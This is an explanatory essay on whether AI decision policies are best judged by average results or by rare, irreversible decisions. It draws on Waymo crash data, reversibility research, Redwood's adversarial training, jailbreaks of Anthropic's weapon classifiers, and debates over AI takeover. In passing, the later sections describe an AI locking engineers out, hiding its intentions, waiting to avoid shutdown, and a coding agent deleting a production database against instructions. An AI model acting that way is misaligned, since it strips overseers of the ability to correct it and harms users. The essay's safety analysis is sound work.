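# Judging an AI's decision policy by repeated performance or by single high-stakes decisions

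## Decision policies and the two ways of judging them

A decision policy is the rule or trained disposition that determines how a system acts in each situation. A bank clerk who follows a manual for loan applications has one, and so does an AI agent, a program in which a language model runs code, sends messages or operates other software. One AI policy may govern millions of decisions, nearly all of them small and easy to correct but a few high-stakes and irreversible. Some evaluators judge a policy by its overall results across all its decisions, while others judge it by whether it gets the rare, high-stakes ones right. These two tests can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders, so the choice of test affects which model a company deploys and which actions it lets the model take on its own.

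### One policy, many decisions

"Policy" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to the probability of selecting each possible action, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one action. Otherwise it is stochastic and can lead to different actions in the same situation. Because an agent seldom sees the whole state of the world, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases the policy on the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

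For a language model, the mapping is the model itself. It takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore treats "model" and "policy" as interchangeable. An action in the everyday sense, such as issuing a refund, is a long series of token choices. To find out what the model will do with an unusual request, an evaluator has to run it on that request or a similar one.

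Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that fix this mapping, and copying them costs very little. A developer can therefore serve one policy to all its customers at once. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, draws on the traffic of thousands of customers and samples 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. In a separate analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

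The members of a human profession may together make this many decisions too, but their blind spots differ, while copies of a model share the same ones. If the model misreads a certain kind of request, its copies will tend to misread it wherever it appears, so their failures are correlated through a common cause. Customers add their own instructions, tools and permissions, which weakens the correlation but does not eliminate it.

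### What each standard asks

The repeated-performance standard judges a policy by its total or average results over many decisions. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this standard is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

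He also states the idea formally. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining can account for a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a model that does what its overseers want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision is then of the order of ρk/√T, which is a hundredth of ρk over 10,000 decisions and a thousandth over a million. Early mistakes therefore matter less to the average as decisions accumulate. But the bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before anyone can correct the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy most of the value there is, ρ is so large that the bound permits the loss people were worried about.

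*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and this one works only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. In high-stakes settings, developers cannot rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady, so a central premise of the argument fails.

The single-case standard is whether a policy decides correctly in rare, one-off, high-stakes cases, regardless of its record elsewhere. Its most familiar version comes from medicine. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) explains that developers train diagnostic models to minimise average error across all patients. Because each patient counts once in that average, common presentations dominate it. In one of the article's scenarios, a young woman with an ectopic pregnancy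 arrives with fatigue and vague abdominal discomfort. The hospital's early-warning system, which learned mostly from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, issues no alert. The article argues that clinicians owe each patient individual consideration, and that a model's success with other patients does not justify failing this one.

An average can hide large differences in performance between cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, with and without an AI early-warning tool. Compared with working unaided, they judged the patients' condition 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. Whether such a tool helps on average depends on how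 often it misleads, but the average would not show whether the misleading predictions were for patients who were about to collapse.

### Irreversible actions

Here, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost before the harm occurs. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on cost, timing and who can restore the loss. Other definitions also allow for degrees. For example, *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible when no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive".

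*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures how much it costs to undo an action. An action is reversible within a budget k if, after each of its possible outcomes, later actions can lead back to the starting state at a total cost of at most k. In the paper's example, a shopping agent pays 10 to return a shipped item and 1 for every other step. Putting an item in the cart is reversible for 1. After placing an order, the agent can cancel, search again and refill the cart for 3 if the item hasn't shipped, but the same recovery costs 12 if it has. Both figures assume the item doesn't sell out while the agent is putting it back in the cart. If it does, the agent must search again, and since this can happen any number of times, the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

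Authority matters as much as price. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, an actor who can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They sort agents' actions into five classes:

- R0 actions have no external effect.
- R1 actions are restorable.
- R2 actions allow compensation at a bounded cost.
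- R3 actions need a human, an outside process or unbounded effort to repair.
- R4 actions are irreversible.

The boundaries proved hard to apply. Sufi rated 148 software tools using AI suggestions. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and put 67 in a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could perform the recovery.

An undo command can also run successfully but leave the damage in place or add to it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the copy saved before an agent's edit always erased whatever a later writer had added. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release.

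An action's reversibility doesn't determine its severity. Sending an email with a spelling mistake is irreversible but almost harmless, and an action with a known remedy may hurt somebody before the remedy arrives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility and severity separately. The EU AI Act links the two in *Article 7*. When the European Commission proposes additions to the list of high-risk uses, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes, but it can never count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

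### Two policies compared

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A decision with a 1 percent chance of costing 1,000 euros, and no other risk, has an expected loss of 10 euros. A policy's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses of all its decisions.

Suppose a company must choose between two policies for making 100,000 decisions, 100 of which are irreversible. Policy A makes fewer mistakes on routine decisions, but Policy B is far more dependable on irreversible ones.

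| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions right (of 99,900) | 98% | 95% |
| Irreversible decisions right (of 100) | 90% | 99.9% |
| Expected routine errors | 1,998 | 4,995 |
| Expected irreversible errors | 10 | 0.1 |
| Overall accuracy | about 98.0% | about 95.0% |

On overall accuracy A wins by three percentage points. It also makes a hundred times as many irreversible errors. To compare the two on expected loss, let a routine error cost 1 unit and an irreversible error cost w units:

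- Expected loss of A = 1,998 + 10w
- Expected loss of B = 4,995 + 0.1w

A has the lower expected loss when 1,998 + 10w is less than 4,995 + 0.1w, so the break-even weight is 2,997 ÷ 9.9, or about 303. If a routine error wastes 20 euros of somebody's time, A is the better choice only if an irreversible error costs less than about 6,000 euros on average. A misdirected email probably costs less than that, but a deleted customer database probably costs more.

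Anyone who ranks the two by overall accuracy has in effect set w to 1.

The break-even weight is the product of two ratios: the number of routine decisions for each irreversible one, here 999, and A's advantage on routine decisions divided by B's advantage on irreversible ones, here 0.03 ÷ 0.099. The result is therefore sensitive to how rare irreversible decisions are, and the example's 0.1 percent is only an assumption. Anthropic, using its own model as the classifier, found that 0.8 percent of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. With 800 irreversible decisions in 100,000 and the same error rates, the break-even weight falls to about 38. B doesn't necessarily win more easily in practice, because Anthropic's category includes acts as ordinary as emailing a customer. A wider definition of "irreversible" favors B by including more cases, but it also favors A by lowering the average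 harm of each.

### What a severity weight leaves open

Much of the dispute over averages is about unweighted averages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that mean success rates, the usual measure for agents, count a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. They cite the coding assistant that erased a production database against instructions. Someone who judges by totals can meet this objection and still use an average, by giving worse errors more weight. If an irreversible error has a weight of 1,000, the expected losses are 11,998 for A and 5,095 for B. The repeated-performance standard now favors B, without any appeal to the special importance of single cases. Massachusetts General Hospital similarly proposes heavier penalties for errors on rare but severe conditions, with clinicians and ethicists deliberating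 over the size of the penalties.

Someone still has to choose the weight, and a choice that looks cautious may not change the result. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations of an agent's constraints as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a high violation counts four times as much as a low one. They designed this scale for comparing violations with one another. It would work poorly for weighing a violation against a routine slip, because with a ratio of four instead of 303, A wins the example easily. They don't use it that way. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that rare catastrophes disappear in an average, and treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

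In the example, an estimate of w that might be off by a factor of two is accurate enough to decide the comparison if it lies near 20 or near 5,000, but not if it lies near 300. Some losses may have no finite weight. If no quantity of routine benefit could make up for a death, then w is infinite, and any difference in irreversible errors decides the comparison. A policy that got every routine decision wrong would then beat A if it made fewer irreversible errors, which few people would accept either.

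B's 99.9 percent accuracy on irreversible decisions was also an assumption. The case for B depends on this figure, but it is the hardest one in the table to check because irreversible decisions are assumed to be rare. If B in fact gets only 95 percent of them right, its expected irreversible errors rise from 0.1 to 5 and the break-even weight nearly doubles, to about 599. At 90 percent, B has no advantage left on these decisions, so no weight would make it the better policy.

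Adding the harms together lets some 300 small annoyances, spread over 300 people, offset the ruin of one person, a trade-off that is wrong on some moral views. It also leaves out how losses cluster. Suppose A's irreversible errors all come from a single flaw, which has a 10 percent chance of appearing and spoils all 100 irreversible decisions if it does. The expected number of errors is still 10, the same as if each decision carried an independent 10 percent risk, but an organisation that could absorb ten such errors might not survive a hundred. Some other measures, such as conditional value at risk (the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases), do reflect this difference.

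These difficulties have led to three positions. Defenders of the repeated-performance standard judge a policy by a properly weighted total over all its decisions, because a policy operates repeatedly. Defenders of the single-case standard consider a policy bad if it decides wrongly when an action is rare, grave and final, however good its total. A mixed standard uses the average for reversible decisions and a separate, stricter limit for irreversible ones, which routine success cannot relax.

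## The case for judging by performance over many decisions

In his 1878 essay "The Doctrine of Chances", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a puzzle about cards to argue that probability gives nobody a reason to act in a single case considered alone. If he was right, a risky choice can be reasonable only as one of many, so the repeated-performance standard is more than a convenience for people with plenty of data.

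### Peirce's two packs

Peirce imagined a man who must draw a card just once, either from a pack of 25 red cards and one black or from a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Peirce thought the man should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but he had trouble reconciling this with his own account of probability.

On Peirce's account, probability belongs to kinds of inference. An inference is probable if inferences of the same kind lead from true premises to true conclusions in a high proportion of cases, where that proportion approaches a fixed value as cases accumulate. "This card comes from the mostly red pack, so it is red" is right 25 times in 26. A single draw has no such proportion, because the card is either red or black. If the man chooses the mostly red pack and draws its one black card, he can say he acted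 according to reason, but Peirce answers that this would only show his reason to be worthless, and that drawing a red card would be a happy accident.

A lifetime of risks differs from the single draw only in degree, because it is also finite and its results may not match the probabilities. A gambler who plays long enough will lose his entire fortune in a run of losses. Peirce wrote that even a careful insurance company must eventually suffer losses that put it out of business.

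He responded by widening the reasoner's interests to cover an unlimited community, in which draws of this kind go on indefinitely. "Logic is rooted in the social principle," he concluded. A soldier who runs at a wall knows that he will probably be shot, but also that the fort will fall if the whole regiment runs with him. The man with the cards doesn't have to be that brave, only to see that somebody who cared equally about every possible draw of this kind would choose the mostly red pack, and then do the same.

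Many people will feel that the man has a good reason for his own sake, and he does under some other theories of probability, such as those that treat probability as a degree of belief. The repeated-performance standard requires only a weaker claim than Peirce's, which is that when a single rule covers many cases, the rule is as good as their combined results.

An AI policy applies to many decisions, so it already has the community that Peirce's man had to imagine. Suppose a developer must settle in advance which pack a model will choose, and copies of the model will face the choice 26,000 times. If the copies always choose the mostly red pack, the expected result is 25,000 red cards and 1,000 black ones. The standard deviation is about 31, so in roughly 19 out of 20 such series the number of red cards will fall within 62 of 25,000. Always choosing the mostly black pack reverses the figures.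 The man had to gamble on a single card, but the developer can predict the overall result closely. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has examined this difference in perspective for designers of artificial agents.

However, the draws in this example are independent, whereas the failures of a model's copies are often correlated. Also, 1,000 people still draw black. Discussions of whether repetition makes such a risk acceptable usually start with the economist Paul Samuelson's example of a repeated bet.

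### Rules and broken legs

In studies comparing the two, statistical formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts, even though patients and defendants differ in ways that Peirce's cards don't and an expert can study each person individually. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and in all but one a simple formula did at least as well as the clinicians. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6 to 16 percent.

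Consistency explains part of the advantage. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had each diagnosed the same 861 patients from a personality test. He built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

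Meehl also described a case in which people should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, yet their effect on cinema-going is obvious.

Experts find too many exceptions like the broken leg. In a 1989 review of the evidence, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that experts who were free to overrule a formula made more bad corrections than good ones. In a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula means giving the opposite answer, so it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. If the formula is right 80 percent of the time overall, the expert has to pick out cases where it is right less than half the time. A broken leg clearly identifies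 such a case, but a hunch about somebody's manner usually doesn't.

This threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that following the formula when it is wrong does w times as much harm as overruling it when it is right. Overruling then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the formula is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + w). That threshold is one half if the two errors are equally harmful, but only 1 percent if w is 99. An agent that stops to ask before it deletes a database may therefore have the better policy even if 98 of every 100 stops are unnecessary. Studies in Meehl's tradition mostly compared accuracy without weighting errors by the harm they cause, so they are better evidence against making exceptions freely in ordinary cases than against caution before irreversible actions.

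Someone who judges a policy by its total performance can accept exceptions of either kind. "Follow the formula unless the leg is broken" is itself a rule, and we can tell whether the exception improves decisions by checking the results across all the cases in which somebody invokes it.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), extended the case for mechanical prediction to rare, one-of-a-kind decisions. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, in Communications of the ACM, disputes this, arguing that rules learned from past data suit recurring problems, while some of the most consequential decisions require a person to go against the data. It cites evidence that venture-capital investors who rely on data analytics lean towards start-ups that resemble earlier ones, and that these are less likely to become major successes. If so, the investors'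 rule is also bad when judged by repeated performance. Venture funds depend on a few enormous returns, so a rule that picks many modest survivors but misses the biggest successes can earn little overall despite a good hit rate.

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence against a general preference for formulas. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied first court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation from a risk-scoring system that uses age and criminal history. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would have done worse than the judge alone, and would have required cash bail from more people who would have committed no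 crime if released. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. These findings count against that scoring system and that model, but they rest on comparing errors over many cases.

Meehl's evidence is also not a reason to trust an AI system merely because it is a machine. Goldberg's formulas always gave the same answer for the same scores, but a language model that samples its words may give different answers to the same input.

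### Cars that are only somewhat better

Road traffic is the best-known application of the argument, because many people die while a safer alternative is held back. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, as an answer to him.

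Kalra and Groves published *The Enemy of Good* in 2017, some years before driverless taxis opened to the public. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars to be sold once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios that varied how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

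The gain comes late because the deaths avoided in a year are roughly the yearly deaths, times the share of driving that the cars do, times their safety advantage. With 35,200 deaths, a 10 percent share and a 10 percent advantage, that is 352. With an 80 percent share and a 90 percent advantage, it is about 25,300. Reaching the second state ten years sooner could save up to a quarter of a million people, far more than the first state would save in the same period. The largest benefits assume that early deployment makes the cars spread and improve faster. Even if it doesn't, the permissive policy would still save some lives, provided the cars were 10 percent safer, which takes a great many miles to establish. Waiting might be better if an early crash set the whole technology back.

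### Waymo's crash record

We can now compare the forecast with data from a real fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and official mileage for ordinary streets. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where its cars drive most within each city, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

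| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on graphs. The ranges in the last column are based on its crash counts and on the assumptions that crashes are independent and the human rate is exactly known, so they leave out any error in the human benchmark. The interval is widest for the most serious crashes because there were only about 3 of them, compared with 58 expected. That count also depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more crashes of this severity would lower the reduction to about 90 percent.

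The injury benchmark corrects for the 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the reconstruction covers only the ways people cause fatal crashes, and an automated car may cause them in other ways.

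An outside check found a smaller but still large effect. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of nonfatal injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). Waymo supplied the mileage for this study too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't use mileage and instead compares the mix of crash types. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but the mix can't be used to measure how often the cars crash.

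These comparisons have limits. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets mapped in advance. The total also combines many software versions, so it covers a series of policies, and an update may behave differently from earlier versions. Waymo approves releases using a separate safety case rather than the total, and each new configuration must meet its acceptance criteria before deployment.

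Still, it is hard to think of a plausible correction that would show the average human driver to be safer than the policies that produced these miles. The record provides much less evidence about Kalra and Groves's proposal, because Waymo hasn't tested what happens when a country allows cars that are only 10 percent better than human drivers. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd had already put the crash rate of cars in Google's self-driving programme, which became Waymo, 64 percent below that of human drivers.

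### Who is harmed

One objection to all such figures is that a total doesn't show who is harmed. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, counting one person for each crash prevented. The figure is the difference between about 1,024 expected injury crashes and about 183 actual ones, so nobody can identify the people who avoided injury. Some of the people hurt in the 183 crashes might have been unharmed if a human had been driving.

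Defenders of totals can answer part of this by breaking the total down. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists, so the company's passengers did not gain at the expense of people outside the car. But the gains are uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, while rear-end crashes fell by only 48 percent. The overall reduction was 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles.

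Dividing the results into finer groups soon leaves too little data in each. Teoh and colleagues recorded only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so cyclists might have been much safer or in much greater danger than around human drivers. Waymo's later and larger count suggests they were safer, but its published categories don't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. If the cars were worse at noticing wheelchairs, a 93 percent reduction for pedestrians as a whole could easily hide it.

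The other reply is that if the new policy lowers the danger for every group on the street, everyone, including the people it later injures, has reason to prefer it before anyone knows who will be hurt. Keeping human drivers also has victims, whom the objection tends to leave out. This is a good reply where the risk falls for everybody. It fails when one group bears the danger and another gets the benefit, and a total doesn't show which is happening. Also, unlike Peirce's card player, who chooses to care about other people's draws, a pedestrian becomes part of Waymo's total without being asked.

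### What a single crash can show

The public often judges by single crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes, although they may not represent the wider record. In 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

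Defenders of the repeated-performance standard reply that a vivid crash can mislead people about which policy is safer. With about 3 serious crashes on Waymo's record, a fourth would raise the estimated rate by a third but leave it some 93 percent below the human benchmark. Returning to human drivers because of that crash would lead to more injuries. The half a million deaths that Kalra and Groves estimate would result from the same mistake on a national scale, if their assumptions hold.

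A developer still can't ignore the public reaction to a crash, because the reaction affects the total. Suppose a particular kind of crash has a 10 percent chance of ending a programme that would otherwise prevent 1,000 serious injuries. Each such crash then adds an expected 100 serious injuries to the harm it causes directly. Counting these injuries makes the developer much more careful about crashes that alarm people. But it also makes the choice of the better policy depend partly on public alarm, whether or not that alarm is justified, and in practice it brings judging by the total closer to the single-case standard.

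Even someone who judges only by totals can have good grounds for taking an entire fleet off the road after one crash, if the crash exposes a flaw that every car shares and that the earlier safety estimate left out. Cruise's cars shared their software, so what one did after a collision was evidence of what the others would do in the same situation. Millions of uneventful miles couldn't have supplied that evidence, because the situation had hardly ever come up.

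## The case for judging by single high-stakes decisions

The case for judging an AI's decision policy by single high-stakes decisions begins with decisions where correction comes too late, because the first mistake destroys what the correction would have protected. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can take its fleet off the road after a crash and correct the software before the cars drive again. The crash then becomes one mistake in a long and improving record.

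### Why retraining repairs small mistakes

In the low-stakes settings that Paul Christiano describes, where a few decisions never matter much, developers don't have to foresee the difficult cases. They can deploy the system, see what goes wrong and retrain it on the results. If a shop's refund agent starts receiving a new kind of request, it may handle these requests badly for a while, but they soon enter its training data and its performance recovers.

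Christiano's bound on the total shortfall shows when this works. The shortfall is at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that keep learning while in use. In convex problems, roughly those where a learner can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than the ones near it, the usual training method makes smaller mistakes as data accumulate, so their total grows with √T instead of T. Christiano expects similar results for neural networks, whose training isn't a convex problem, but has no proof of this.

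If k is 100 and T is a million, the bound is 100,000ρ (ignoring the constant), a tenth of the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. If k is 1,000, the bound equals that worst possible loss and is useless. A popular model makes many decisions between updates, so k can easily be that large. Tighter bounds exist for delayed feedback, but they are also multiples of ρ.

The bound, ρk√T, is also never smaller than ρ, however long the system runs, because k and √T are both at least 1. The guarantee therefore allows one decision of the worst kind, even if that decision would kill thousands of people.

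A single decision can also end the corrections. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. An agent that locks the engineers out of its servers violates this condition even if it has done little other harm, because from then on k has no limit.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the combined effect of those steps, and retraining wouldn't help because overseers can correct only the mistakes they recognise. Judging an AI by single high-stakes decisions can also miss this kind of damage. For example, a lending model that relaxes its criteria slightly every week could ruin a bank without ever making a decision serious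 enough for an evaluator to inspect.

### Training against rare failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to train a system for settings where one failure could be catastrophic. Christiano had proposed the project. They define a high-stakes setting as one with a measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assume that people can check tens of thousands of outputs for catastrophes during training, but not the hundreds of millions that the system may produce in deployment.

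The team used injury to a fictional character as a mild stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any addition that injured a character. After training the classifier on ordinary examples, the team ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which attackers look for inputs that fool a model and developers then train the model on those inputs. Contractors first wrote deceptive examples by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

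With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Yet on about 100,000 ordinary story continuations, each classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. The test on ordinary cases showed no difference between the classifiers, although the final one took at least twice as long to fool. That is good evidence for the single-case objection to averages. The results are less encouraging about the remedy, since contractors with the tool could still fool the final classifier in under half an hour on average. Their later examples tended to be borderline, but the researchers could still construct ones with direct injuries.

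Redwood later developed AI control, an approach that assumes a model may be trying to cause harm and tests whether monitoring would stop it. Anthropic built classifiers that block instructions for making weapons such as chemical agents, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack them. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using the same method on every level. These classifiers guarded a far more capable model than Redwood's story generator, but determined attackers could still find rare failures.

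### The first critical try

If an AI became able to overpower humanity, its choice whether to do so would be the most extreme high-stakes decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote of the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with the institute's president, Nate Soares, develops the argument by dividing AI development into the time before an AI can overpower humanity and the time after. An AI in the earlier period can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, but one in the later period must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed".

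Developers can learn only from experiments they survive, so all their evidence comes from before an AI is able to take over. A capable AI can work out whether it has a real chance of taking over, and this directly affects what it will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing whether a colleague would make a trustworthy dictator by giving him mock powers over a town where the residents can still beat him up. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real opportunity, or read its intentions from its internal workings. To predict from this how a more intelligent successor would act, they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. They can't test that theory on an AI that could take over without risking a takeover, and if the theory is wrong, they don't get a second attempt.

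Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), says that experiments on weaker systems teach something, but perhaps not enough, though critics often take the argument to mean that they teach nothing. NASA, for example, had experience from earlier probes when it launched Mars Observer in 1992, yet it lost contact with the spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was an explosion, after propellant vapours had leaked and accumulated during 11 months in space.

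His other space example is closer to the problem of correction. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, six years after it landed on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a fix, so in Christiano's terms, one decision had made k infinite.

These cases show that a first attempt can fail despite good theory and careful testing. They don't show how likely failure is for AI. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that if we never want something to happen, we have to avoid it the first time it could happen. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in this sense, since the water could contain deadly poison, but people don't worry because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people sometimes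 get complex things right at the first attempt. The Moon landing succeeded because engineers could learn enough from similar problems with lower stakes. Carlsmith thinks the core worry is that AI developers may be unable to do the same.

He also suggests that perhaps no single AI system will ever be in a position to take over, if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. But if development continues unabated, he thinks some group of AI systems will probably be able to take over eventually by coordinating, which would be a different kind of critical try.

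### Whether smaller failures teach enough

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try but expects developers to learn a great deal beforehand. He argues that they will train systems continuously as intelligence gradually increases, so their methods won't have to work across a sudden jump. He also thinks they can study in advance how an AI might behave well only to deceive them.

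Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, gives a fuller version of this reply in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable and somewhat more involved in the economy than the last. At each stage, developers generalise from many earlier models to the next. If models tended to pursue hidden goals, he would expect visible harm, and then greater harm, well before any of them could take over. To avoid this, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He also objects that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. He still thinks humanity could have many chances to get AI safety right and miss them all, so he isn't predicting a good outcome.

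Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy for early AI systems of roughly human ability on a similar hope. The strategy prioritizes safeguards that would let developers notice and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. It in effect tries to keep the setting low-stakes, and it works only while a misaligned model can't evade those safeguards.

All of these replies depend on bad tendencies appearing while people can still respond. Several commenters on Barak's post doubt that they will. An AI that expects people to shut it down after a moderate harm has a reason to wait, and developers who train away every misbehaviour they observe may end up with models that only seem better. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee time to react either. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes Collier, a reviewer of the book, who infers from slow or even fairly fast continuous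 progress that "we'll have more than one shot". Yudkowsky answers this kind of inference with the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. German units crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences before the next unit arrived. Gradual progress helps only if developers learn each lesson and apply it before the more dangerous system arrives.

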